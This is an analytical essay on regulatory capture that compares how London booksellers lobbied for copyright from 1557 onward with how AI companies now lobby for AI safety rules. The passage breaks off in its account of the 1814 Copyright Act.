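# How incumbents may shape AI safety rules in their favor: lessons from the history of copyright

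## What is regulatory capture, and why compare copyright with AI safety?

Regulatory capture occurs when the affected industry steers a rule or regulator away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in railroads, trucking, airlines and banking. Copyright offers a longer case history, in which publishers, record companies and film studios repeatedly persuaded lawmakers over three centuries to expand copyright's scope and extend its duration. AI safety law is only a few years old, and some of the companies it would bind are asking for more of it.

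In both fields, the party asking for a rule often says it will help someone else, the rule's stated beneficiary. Publishers said they wanted to help authors, learning or the public, and the leading AI companies say they want to protect the public from AI risks. The difference between advocate and beneficiary raises suspicion but proves nothing, since a company can want a rule for profit and still be right about it. On December 2, 2026, the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits on competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) relayed the column and added, in one sentence and without evidence, that the companies might only want to block new competitors. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objected more specifically that the companies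 had asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that handles only AI, and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). The journalist Timothy Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. These are opinion pieces, and judging whether they are right requires a theory of how capture happens and a standard of proof.

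### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

A tariff may give a handful of firms a great deal by taking a little from each of millions of people. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why those millions usually do not vote it down, even in a democracy. Lobbying takes time and money, but a successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did not help. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others.

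If a rule is worth V to a group of n equal members, and a campaign for it costs C, a member who pays for the campaign alone comes out ahead only when V/n is greater than C. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) notes that each firm in a two-firm industry keeps half of what its own lobbying wins, while each member of a group of ten keeps a tenth and each member of a group of a million keeps a millionth. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to four firms. Each consumer loses a dollar, which is too little to justify an hour spent reading the bill. Each firm gains $25 million, so any one of them could fund a $5 million campaign alone and still profit.

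Olson found the pattern in the American lobbying registers of the late 1940s, where 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups sometimes organize too, but they need to offer members something besides lobbying. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product.

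Olson argued that single industries have this advantage on narrow questions, but business as a whole does not. On questions that divide the country, an industry faces opposition from organized labor and other large groups. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed.

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, an article of 1971, built on this. Where most economists had treated regulation as a remedy for market failure that sometimes went wrong, Stigler proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. ProMarket (2021) traces the step from Olson: compact, well-informed producers face scattered consumers who know little about the matter, and the producers win. (Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese,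 in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

An industry may prefer rules to cash because a cash subsidy draws in new firms, and the existing ones have to share it with them. A quota avoids this problem if the industry can limit who receives it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Stigler therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938.

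Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits. Every state had them by the early 1930s, and railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had reason to want them low. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks competed less over long distances) and where the roads were better. The result for roads fits the thesis a little less well, because road damage is a public concern. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, with only nine of 22 coefficients statistically significant.

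A rule that favors large firms may still be worth having. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman made this point, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) recounts. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many small banks to exit.

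### Bootleggers and Baptists

Olson and Stigler explain who pays for a campaign, but say less about why it so often comes with a moral argument. Bruce Yandle wrote about this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had gone into government expecting to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised to find that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. His theory is named after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

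Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that a lasting rule needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also argued that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want a ban on Sunday sales, but not on Sunday drinking. For example, the American Clean Air Act of 1977 required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even if the plant burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the East, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner western coal. According to Yandle, the signs of such an alliance include stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms, and grandfather clauses, which exempt firms already in the market.

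The Baptists can still be right. Air pollution, for example, does harm people. Yandle's theory is a reason to examine how a rule is drafted rather than what it aims to do, because another version may protect people just as well while helping the bootlegger less.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject Stigler's view that one can infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. They argue that every rule moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always succeeds. They also object to the use of an 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only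 that one interested observer expected it.

Carpenter and Moss's own test is harder to pass. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry knowingly acted to bring about an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider probably the closest American case, doesn't pass, because they find insufficient proof that the airlines caused the shift.

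Defining the public interest is the hardest part. An article in ProMarket suggests using the statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld, so that an agency is captured if it departs from them under industry pressure. This test works tolerably well for agencies but is little use for copyright, where the suspicion is that industry shaped the statutes themselves. In AI, experts don't even agree on what regulation should achieve. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 different aims for regulation from 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 sessions, and no other aim came up in more than seven.

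Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a rule would bring society a net benefit of 100 without industry influence. If influence cuts that to 60, capture is weak, and the public is still better off with the rule than with none. If influence makes the net benefit negative, capture is strong, and the options are to repeal the rule or replace it completely. People who loosely allege capture often call for repeal without asking how strong the capture is, even though repeal is sometimes what the regulated industry wanted.

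### What a captured rule looks like

Stigler worried about rules that shut out rivals, such as a licence that incumbents (firms already established in a market) hold and newcomers cannot get. Industry influence can also weaken a rule until it binds nobody, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The agency may stop enforcing a rule that is still formally in place, or a weak federal rule may displace stronger state ones. In the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the old account of incumbents buying entry barriers is less and less accurate now that so much regulation concerns health, safety and the environment.

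A third possibility is that regulators come to see the world as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that officials are drawn to the views of people they admire, resemble or meet often, even without a bribe or the promise of a job. Cultural capture can lead to either a barrier or a gutted rule. Carpenter and Moss expect the gutted rule more often, because firms unite more easily behind lower costs than behind a barrier that hurts some of them.

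One of Kwak's cases shows how hard it is to identify capture. In 1992, Barbara Smiley of California sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule defining late fees as "interest", which left Citibank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. This looks like capture, but one can argue that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everyone. Even after the crash of 2008, Kwak declines to attribute financial deregulation as a whole to capture, because its defenders had a plausible case at the time.

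In early 2024, Wei and colleagues found that most of the experts they interviewed about AI feared missing or overly weak rules more than rules that keep out competitors. Most did not think American AI policy was captured. Those interviews are nearly three years old, and none of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also insist that influence alone is not capture, since regulators need technical knowledge that often only the industry has.

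### What copyright grants and what AI safety rules ask for

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights to copy an original work, sell copies, perform it in public and adapt it. It covers an author's expression but not ideas or facts. When the copyright term ends after a set number of years, the work enters the public domain, where anyone may copy it. The standard justification is that a book costs a lot to write and little to copy, so without protection a rival could undercut the author's edition. The author usually owns the rights at first, then sells or licenses them to an intermediary, a business that stands between creators and the public. Intermediaries pay for printing, recording or filming in advance, and many works never earn that money back. They ask for the rights in return for taking this risk, and an unknown writer is in no position to refuse. For work by employees and some commissioned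 work, American law treats the employer or commissioner as the author from the start, which is how studios come to own films. London's Stationers' Company, a guild of printers and booksellers, controlled such rights before any statute gave them to authors.

AI safety rules apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and to the frontier developers that train them. Testing rules require a developer to check, before release, whether a model could do things like help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish its safety plans and results, and incident reporting rules require it to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Audit rules require an outsider to verify all this. Licensing rules are the strictest, because they bar a developer from training or releasing a model without a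 licence. To spare smaller firms, lawmakers often add a compute threshold, an amount of training computation below which the rules do not apply. The rules are hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and alter, because a developer cannot recall published parameters or watch how people use them. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the US federal government for governing frontier AI with laws written for other industries and purposes.

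### Why the comparison is plausible, and how it may fail

Both fields fit Olson's conditions. A few firms have a great deal at stake in the exact wording of a rule, while the loss to any one reader or AI user is small or hard to foresee. Both also have Baptists with a serious case, since authors need to earn a living and advanced AI may do great harm. Copyright is also useful for comparison because we can already see its consequences. Historians can check who drafted the statutes, what they promised and who collected the money. No one can yet do any of this for AI safety law.

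There are still good reasons to doubt the comparison. Copyright gives its owner something to sell, whereas a safety rule costs money to the company that asks for it. The company gains on its rivals only if the rule costs them proportionally more, as with Peltzman's drug makers, and that has to be shown for each rule. An overlong copyright makes old books more expensive and harder to reuse, but a missing safety rule could lead to deaths, so habitual suspicion of industry requests that does little damage in copyright might do a lot in AI safety. Copyright term was also, for most of its history, the kind of narrow question on which Olson expected an industry to win quietly, while AI companies are making their case in front of a national audience, with large groups ready to oppose them.

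Copyright is also a selected case, one that comes to mind because so many people already suspect capture there. Someone who began with aviation safety might expect AI regulation to turn out differently. Some people who warn of capture also have a stake in the outcome. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture in AI, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and stands to gain from light rules.

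## How did London's booksellers win a monopoly, and how did they lose it?

Between 1557 and 1774, London's book trade kept asking that nobody else should be able to print a text that one of its members had bought. What it offered in return changed with the times. It promised Parliament help against dangerous books in 1643, more learning in 1709 and more tax revenue in 1735. (The "booksellers" in this story were mainly publishers, and when they traded in "copies" they meant the right to print a text.)

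### A charter from the Crown

London's scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers formed a guild in 1403. It asked Henry VIII for a royal charter in 1542 without success, but Queen Mary granted one in 1557. From then on, only members of the guild, the Stationers' Company, could print in England, apart from people with a special privilege from the Crown. The Company then turned this shared monopoly into individual ones. A member who wanted to print a book obtained a licence from the Company's wardens and entered the book in its register, and no other member could then print it (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*). In December 1557 the Company fined the printer Robert Caley four shillings for printing without its licence. The right never expired, and members could sell it or leave it to their heirs. Authors could not hold it because they did not belong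 to the Company.

The charter's preamble contains a complaint about seditious and heretical books. According to Shakespeare Documented's *Worshipful Company of Stationers and Newspaper Makers*, the charter also let the Company search houses for them. Many historians have concluded that the Crown gave the trade a monopoly in exchange for censorship. Deazley doubts it was that simple. Mary still had to issue another proclamation against such books a year later. Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Only about fifty of the roughly 1,600 entries in the register's first fourteen years record an official licence, nearly always from a bishop or archbishop. The book historian John Feather thinks the guild itself sought the charter for its own benefit, as any other trade might have. If so, the preamble's mention of heresy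 is poor evidence of the charter's purpose.

### Censorship in exchange for property

The Company lost its protection in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court whose decrees had regulated printing. Journeymen opened their own shops, and printers copied each other's books. In April 1643 the Company responded with *The Humble Remonstrance*, a petition to Parliament that Rose (2009), in *The Public Sphere and the Emergence of Copyright*, attributes to the pamphleteer Henry Parker.

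The Stationers' Company began its petition with Parliament's concern, the spread of errors and heresies, and claimed that nobody could prosecute the printers as effectively as the Stationers themselves. It then argued that it could do this work only if the trade was orderly and profitable. Poor printers would turn to illegal work, it said, just as hungry cattle break out of an overstocked field and trespass. The Company therefore asked Parliament to limit the number of printing houses and apprentices. It also asked Parliament to stop others from reprinting a stationer's copies, which it said would throw the trade into confusion and harm the state as well as the Company.

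The Company expected Parliament to call this a monopoly. It argued that books were not necessities like food and clothing, and that secure copies would make them cheaper and more plentiful. It added that many authors depended on selling their copies to support their studies, and that some widows and orphans had inherited nothing but copies. The Company also asked why "the production of the Brain" should have less protection in law than any other goods. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) quotes the legal historian Oren Bracha, who regards this as the first substantial claim that copyright should be treated as property.

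Parliament responded with an ordinance on June 14, 1643. Every book now needed an official licence and an entry in the Company's register, and no one could print a registered book without its owner's consent. The Company's officers also got back their power to search and seize. The ordinance gave the Company property rights, but its preamble is about scandalous and seditious papers, so Deazley thinks the offer to suppress harmful books probably did most to persuade Parliament.

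In August 1644 the Company demanded stricter enforcement and named the poet John Milton as an offender. Milton replied with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet against licensing, and blamed the ordinance on the fraud of "old patentees and monopolizers", though he accepted that each stationer should keep his own copies. Rose agrees that the Company's leaders profited well from licensing but thinks they were also sincere. They belonged to a world of processions, furred gowns and strict seniority, and saw themselves as the defenders of good order, so in Yandle's terms they were both bootleggers and Baptists.

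### Parliament lets licensing lapse

After the monarchy returned, Parliament renewed the arrangement in the Licensing Act of 1662. The Act would expire on a set date unless Parliament extended it, a provision now called a sunset clause. In 1695 the Commons refused to renew it. The Lords tried to put the Act back on the list of laws to continue, but gave way on April 18 after the Commons sent them its reasons.

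Those reasons, presented by Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons, concentrated on restraint of trade and the Company's abuse of its position, and had little to do with free speech. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, finds striking parallels between them and the private views of the philosopher John Locke, who had urged his friend Clarke to think of book buyers as well as booksellers. Locke mainly complained that the Company monopolized the classical authors and sold bad editions of them at high prices. He did not object to copyright as such, and suggested that it might last 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

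A committee under Clarke prepared a milder licensing bill, which said nothing about property in books. The Company called an extraordinary meeting and petitioned the Commons, warning that many widows would be ruined. The royal court and the bishops also objected that the bill did not secure property. Clarke and another friend, John Freke, told Locke that the three groups meant different things by "property". The court wanted to keep granting printing patents, and the Company wanted its register to decide who owned what. Clarke and Freke wrote that the bishops had joined in because "they think property a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill died in committee, mainly because it left property out.

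Parliament no longer wanted the service that the Company was offering. By 1704, politicians had made at least a dozen more attempts to regulate the press, but only one succeeded, and it was aimed at blasphemy. Ministers could still prosecute seditious libel under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Each party also feared a licenser from the other, and politicians had begun to find newspapers useful. Rose notes that London had one newspaper when licensing ended and nine or more within a decade, with combined sales of about 44,000 copies a week by 1704.

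### From public order to learning

The novelist and journalist Daniel Defoe supplied a better argument. His *Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704) opposed licensing because it would hold back knowledge. It also attacked printers who reprinted other people's books, because piracy discouraged learning too. In 1705 Defoe complained that an author might study for seven years to finish a work, and a pirate would immediately reprint it at a quarter of the price. The Licensing Act had combined censorship with the protection of copies, but Defoe's argument allowed opponents of censorship to support a separate law on copies.

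*Commentary on Defoe's Essay on the Regulation of the Press 1704* (Deazley, 2008) describes how the book trade used authors' interests in its own lobbying. A pamphleteer in 1706, probably the printer John How, argued that a gentleman who had spent time and fortune on his education deserved the sole right to his book, as the product of his own labor. Without that right, he warned, learned men would stop writing and the bookseller would be "Undone". In February 1707, thirteen leading London booksellers and printers told the Commons that piracy was discouraging learned men from writing useful books, and asked for a law to secure the property in books "purchased from or reserved to, the Authors". On December 12, 1709, a group of booksellers complained again of their own "utter Ruin" and the discouragement of writers.

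The booksellers now petitioned for protection in the name of authors, whose work they bought. Their argument was sound, but it justified only enough protection to keep authors writing, and the booksellers wanted a right that never ended.

### What Parliament changed in 1710

The 1709 petition led to the Statute of Anne, the world's first copyright statute. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) compares the bill that reached the Commons in January 1710 with the Act that Parliament passed in April.

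| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Term for new books | No limit | 14 years, then 14 more for an author still living |
| Term for books already in print | No limit | 21 years |
| Registration | With the Stationers' Company | The same, with a way round a refusal |
| Unreasonably high prices | Officials may intervene | The same |
| Foreign books that anyone may import | Classics and books first printed abroad | Any book in a foreign language printed abroad |
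| Free copies for libraries | 3 | 9 |
| Time allowed for suing | No limit | 3 months |

The bill's preamble had described the "undoubted Property" that authors, and those who bought from them, had in their books. The Commons removed this description. It also changed the title, replacing "securing" property with "vesting" copies in their owners for a limited time. "Securing" implies that the owners already had a right, while "vesting" suggests that Parliament was giving them one. Lawyers were still arguing over the difference sixty years later.

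The Act also ended the Company's control over who could own a copy, since an author or anyone else who acquired one no longer had to be a member. The Company still kept the register, and its clerk might refuse to enter an outsider's book. In that case, the Commons intended the owner to get the same protection by placing a notice in the *London Gazette*, and the clerk would owe £20. But at the last reading the Commons changed "refused" to "refusing", so the clause literally gave the protection to the clerk, and the mistake stayed on the statute book for more than 130 years.

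The price controls were in the bill from the start. The final text, which Tallmo reproduces in *The Statute of Anne, 1710*, let any one of several officials investigate a price that seemed too high and set a lower one. These officials included the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the universities.

The House of Lords added the second 14-year term. The Act said that the right "shall return to the Authors" after the first term if they were still alive. With a single 28-year term, a bookseller would usually have owned the right throughout. Deazley takes this as a deliberate attempt to help authors and nobody else, because no other section mentions authors alone.

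### Did the booksellers win in 1710?

Feather thinks the Act served London's booksellers well. It gave them legal recognition of their copies and a remedy against pirates, and a few London firms continued to dominate English publishing. Even the Act's vagueness helped them, because it never defined "copy" or "property". The leading booksellers knew exactly which customs they wanted to protect and had no reason to ask for definitions.

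Deazley replies that Feather ignores all the ways the Act hurt the booksellers. Cheap foreign editions could now compete with their foreign-language books, which made up about a tenth of London's output. The booksellers also had to give away three times as many library copies and faced possible price controls. They had only three months to sue, and risked paying the other side's legal costs if they did. Another historian, Lyman Ray Patterson, read the Act mainly as a measure against monopoly, which Deazley also finds too narrow. Deazley sees the Act as a bargain Parliament made to promote learning, in which authors and booksellers received a temporary right and the public got more useful books.

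Feather judges the law by its result and Deazley by its purpose, so both may be largely right. The booksellers got much less than they had asked for, but much more than they had after their statutory protection ended in 1695. The 21-year term for books already in print is the hardest part to explain as an encouragement to write, since those books already existed. But Parliament changed almost every other important point in favor of readers, authors or outsiders. Those changes do not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture very well, although the trade had asked for the law and supplied the argument for it.

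### Two failed bills in the 1730s

Protection for the old books, which included some of the trade's most valuable titles, ran out in April 1731. In March 1735 the booksellers asked Parliament for a stronger law. They now stressed that foreign printers, who could buy paper for half the English price, were damaging British industry and the king's revenue. The resulting bill would have protected new books for 21 years and existing ones for another seven.

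An anonymous pamphleteer objected that any reason for a further term now would serve equally well when that term ended. Parliament would have to extend it "again and again", and the result would be "a perpetual Monopoly". The pamphlet also compared copyright to the protection that the state gave inventors, which ended after some years so that the public could benefit. (Later campaigns for longer copyright terms met the same objection.)

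The bill that passed the Commons included some obligations the booksellers did not want. If an owner let a book go out of print, others could publish it. If a bookseller brought out a revised edition, buyers of the first one could get the new material at a proportionate price. But the bill failed in the Lords largely by accident, as Deazley (2008) recounts in *Commentary on the Booksellers' Bill (1737)*. The poet Alexander Pope wanted an excuse to publish his own letters, so he secretly arranged for the notorious bookseller Edmund Curll to print them first. Curll's advertisement wrongly suggested that the book included letters from lords. Printing such letters would have breached parliamentary privilege. The advertisement appeared on May 12, the day the Lords were due to debate the bill. They sent for Curll, postponed the debate and never returned to it.

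A second bill, in 1737, would have done far more for authors. It would have protected a book for the author's life plus eleven years. It also voided any transfer of the right for more than ten years, except by will, because a book's value might not become clear until long after publication. An author whose book did well could then have sold the right again on better terms. This bill also stalled in the Lords. Pope blamed clauses that the Commons had added, but Deazley thinks it more likely that the booksellers stopped supporting a bill that would have made them renegotiate every ten years. Deazley is inferring this, since no document shows them withdrawing their support. If Deazley is right, the booksellers gave up a much longer copyright because authors would have kept too much of it.

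In 1739 Parliament did pass a narrower law against importing reprints of British books. By then the booksellers were turning to the courts.

### The claim to a right without end

The Lord Chancellor had encouraged the booksellers in 1737, in *Baller v. Watson*, by ordering a pirate to stop permanently and hand over his profits. They began to argue that authors had always owned their works under the common law, and that the Statute of Anne had only added some extra penalties. When the Act's 14 or 28 years of protection ended, they said, the older right continued for ever and belonged to whoever had bought it from the author.

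The lawyer William Blackstone defended this theory for the booksellers in 1762, using Locke's idea that people come to own things by working on them. He argued that mental labor was as good a basis for property as physical labor. But Locke had thought a perpetual right to print a book was unreasonable and harmful to learning.

Meanwhile Scottish printers were reprinting books whose statutory copyright had expired. Most sold them in Scotland, the English provinces and America, but in 1763 Alexander Donaldson of Edinburgh opened a shop on the Strand in London. He claimed he did so only because the London booksellers had stopped others from dealing with him. His books cost 30 to 50 percent less than usual. Andrew Millar, a London bookseller, got temporary orders against him from the Court of Chancery. Lord Chancellor Northington soon lifted them, remarking that a permanent owner of a copyright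 could suppress a book as well as publish it.

Millar next sued a weaker opponent, Robert Taylor, a printer from Berwick. Deazley (2008) describes one of the cases in *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)*. The poet Edward Young had sold his rights in the first volume of *Night Thoughts* in the 1740s. Taylor argued that after 14 years the right had gone back to Young, who was then still alive, so the booksellers could not sue. In 1765 the court treated the booksellers as standing in Young's place and protected them for both terms, even though the second term came from the one clause that Parliament had written for authors alone.

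Millar's other case against Taylor concerned *The Seasons*, by the poet James Thomson, who had died in 1748. The poem's statutory protection had expired, so Millar had to rely on a common-law right. Taylor had sold a thousand copies printed by Donaldson, and Millar claimed £200. In April 1769 the Court of King's Bench decided for Millar by three judges to one. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, held that it was just for authors to profit from their own "Ingenuity and Labour", and that this kind of justice was part of the common law. Joseph Yates dissented, arguing that the majority had forgotten "the rest of mankind". He said a perpetual owner could charge any price or keep a book from being printed at all, which would do little to spread learning. Both judges had argued the question before as barristers, Mansfield for the London booksellers and Yates against them.

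Millar had died before the judgment, but in 1770 his executors obtained a permanent order against Taylor. The booksellers had won in court what Parliament had refused them in 1710. But the ruling applied only in England. In 1773 Scotland's highest civil court rejected common-law copyright, as Deazley (2008) reports in *Commentary on Hinton v. Donaldson (1773)*.

### Donaldson's appeal

Donaldson printed *The Seasons*. Thomas Becket, who owned a share in the poem, sued him and won a permanent injunction in 1772. Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and the hearing lasted nearly three weeks in February 1774.

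Tallmo's *Donaldson v. Beckett* reprints a record of the arguments. Edward Thurlow, arguing for Donaldson, said that the booksellers had only recently shown any concern for authors, and had brought them in to give "a colourable face to their monopoly". He was exaggerating, since the booksellers had already mentioned authors in 1643. His colleague John Dalrymple made a stronger point when he asked how a law that gave authors 14 years "and no longer" could encourage learning if they already owned their books for ever.

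Alexander Wedderburn answered for the booksellers that everyone accepted an author's right to an unpublished manuscript, and he asked why publication should end it. He also compared a book with an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets. Someone who makes an orrery is paid in full when it sells, but someone who prints 5,000 books pays for the whole edition up front and may not recover the cost until the last copy sells. This is a good argument for protecting publishers from early competition, but a much weaker one for protecting a poem whose author had been dead for 26 years.

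The Lords asked the senior common-law judges for advice. The Lord Chancellor's questions were mostly about the rights of authors, so Lord Camden, who opposed the booksellers, added two about whether those who bought works from authors could hold perpetual rights in them. Eleven judges answered. For two centuries, most accounts reported that they had decided by six to five that the Statute of Anne had taken away any common-law right. Deazley (2008) argues in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* that the clerks misrecorded one judge, George Nares, and that the true count was six to five for the booksellers.

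The Lords did not have to follow the judges, and they decided for Donaldson. Of the five peers who spoke on the last day, four opposed the common-law right. Camden warned that learning would be "locked up in the hands of the Tonsons and the Lintots", two publishing dynasties, who would charge whatever they liked. Lord Effingham appealed to the freedom of the press (Carter 2015, *Choking the Channel of Public Information*). The peers voted only on whether to lift the order against Donaldson, so historians still disagree about whether they thought the old right had never existed or that the Act had abolished it. Either way, copyright in a published book now lasted only as long as the statute allowed.

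### The Booksellers' Bill of 1774

Within a week the London booksellers went back to the Commons for help. They said they had bought copyrights in good faith, misunderstanding the law, and now faced ruin. The bill they obtained would have given everyone who had already published a book a new exclusive right for 14 years, even if its copyright had expired.

The London booksellers who owned copyrights were no longer the only part of the trade that could lobby. Booksellers from Edinburgh, Glasgow and York petitioned against the bill, as did London stallholders, who owned no copyrights and wanted cheap books to sell. The Edinburgh petitioners openly said that reprinting English books was most of their business. Donaldson protested that Parliament had passed the Statute of Anne to encourage learning and should not now suspend it "for the encouragement of the London booksellers only".

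Johnson (2022), in *The Booksellers' Bill 1774*, argues that the bill was not hopeless from the start. The Commons heard evidence, debated the bill for weeks, and passed it. It failed in early June because the Lords, and Camden in particular, strongly disliked it. On June 1, one peer had reported that most of his colleagues seemed to be against it.

### Why the booksellers lost

Olson's theory predicts that readers would not organize against a monopoly that cost each of them a few shillings, and there is little sign that they did. Donaldson had a great deal to gain from cheap books and could afford to fight for them as far as the House of Lords. He and his readers both needed copyright to end when Parliament had said it would, though their interests were not quite the same. Johnson notes that Donaldson cut prices partly by shortening texts, and that opponents accused him of reprinting books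 the statute still protected.

Judges often helped the booksellers. Northington, Yates and the Scottish court resisted them, but for decades English courts gave them orders against rivals, and in 1769 King's Bench gave them the permanent right they wanted. Even in 1774, most of the judges who advised the Lords took their side, if Deazley's count is right. The booksellers argued mostly about what authors deserved, which was an easier way to win a permanent right than asking for a permanent monopoly.

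The House of Lords stopped every attempt by the booksellers to lengthen copyright, although the Commons passed three bills for them. But the Lords were not a reliable safeguard. The 1735 bill failed because of a misleading advertisement, and the 1737 bill may have failed because the booksellers themselves had turned against it. The Lords did not clearly reject what the booksellers wanted until 1774.

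Parliament did not object to perpetual copyright as such. In 1775 Oxford and Cambridge asked for a permanent right to books that authors had given them, so that the profits could support education. Both houses agreed in little over a month. The Act stated where the money was to go, and a university that sold one of these copyrights would lose the privilege.

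## How did copyright grow from 14 years to life plus 70?

After the House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright in 1774, anyone who wanted longer protection had to ask a legislature for it. Legislatures granted it "again and again", as the pamphleteer of 1735 had predicted.

| Law | Copyright term | Who asked | In whose name | Existing works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1710 | 14 years, plus 14 if the author was alive | London booksellers | Authors and learning | Covered, for 21 years |
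| US 1790 | 14 years, plus 14 if the author was alive | Individual authors | Authors and learning | Covered |
| Britain 1814 | 28 years, or the author's life if longer | Booksellers (28 years); one member of Parliament (life) | Authors | Covered, mainly for living authors |
| US 1831 | 28 years, plus 14 | The lexicographer Noah Webster | Authors and their families | Covered if still in copyright |
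| Britain 1842 | Life plus 7 years, or 42 years if longer | Authors, later joined by publishers | Authors and their families | Covered, with limits on publishers |
| US 1909 | 28 years, plus 28 | Authors, publishers and composers | Authors | Covered if still in copyright |
| US 1976 | Life plus 50 years | Copyright industries, authors, a church | Authors | Covered, for 75 years in all |
| EU 1993 | Life plus 70 years | The European Commission | Authors' descendants and the single market | Covered, and some expired copyrights revived |
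| US 1998 | Life plus 70 years | Songwriters, heirs, music publishers, studios | Authors' families and American trade | Covered, for 95 years in all |
| EU 2011 | 70 years for sound recordings, up from 50 | Record companies and performers | Ageing performers and session musicians | Covered if still protected |

Suppose a writer publishes a book at 35 and dies at 75. British law would have protected the book for 28 years under the 1710 act, 40 under the 1814 act and 47 under the 1842 act. In the United States, it would have had 56 years under the 1909 Act, 90 under the 1976 Act and 110 under the 1998 Act. An early death makes the term under the last two acts much shorter. Nova Southeastern University's *The Shocking Truth Behind the Passage of the Sonny Bono Copyright Extension!*, a skeptical look at the 1998 law, gives the example of the songwriter Kurt Cobain, who died in 1994. The songs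 on his band's 1993 album get 71 years, only 15 more than the 1909 Act allowed.

All ten laws also covered existing works. A longer term cannot encourage anyone to write a book that has already been written, so supporters of retroactive extension usually appealed to fairness, the needs of authors' families, foreign trade or the cost of preserving old works.

### A lifetime term that nobody campaigned for

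In the 1810s, London's booksellers cared less about the length of copyright than about the free copies they had to give libraries. A court ruled in 1812 that they owed libraries eleven copies of every new book, including books they had not registered, and they asked Parliament for relief. Supporters of the universities had already suggested in 1808 that libraries get their copies and that, in exchange, every copyright last 28 years even if the author died early. But the publisher Thomas Longman told a Commons committee in 1813 that a fixed 28 years would bring publishers no significant benefit.

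Two groups of authors petitioned for the resulting bill in June 1814. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Copyright Act 1814*, doubts that this was the first time authors had lobbied Parliament for themselves. The petitions are lost, but a letter from a similar campaign in 1818 survives. In it, the printer John Nichols told an author that the booksellers' committee thought his case "a very hard one", and that the booksellers' solicitor, Sharon Turner, would write a petition for him to save him the trouble and expense. Deazley thinks Turner probably drafted the 1814 petitions too.

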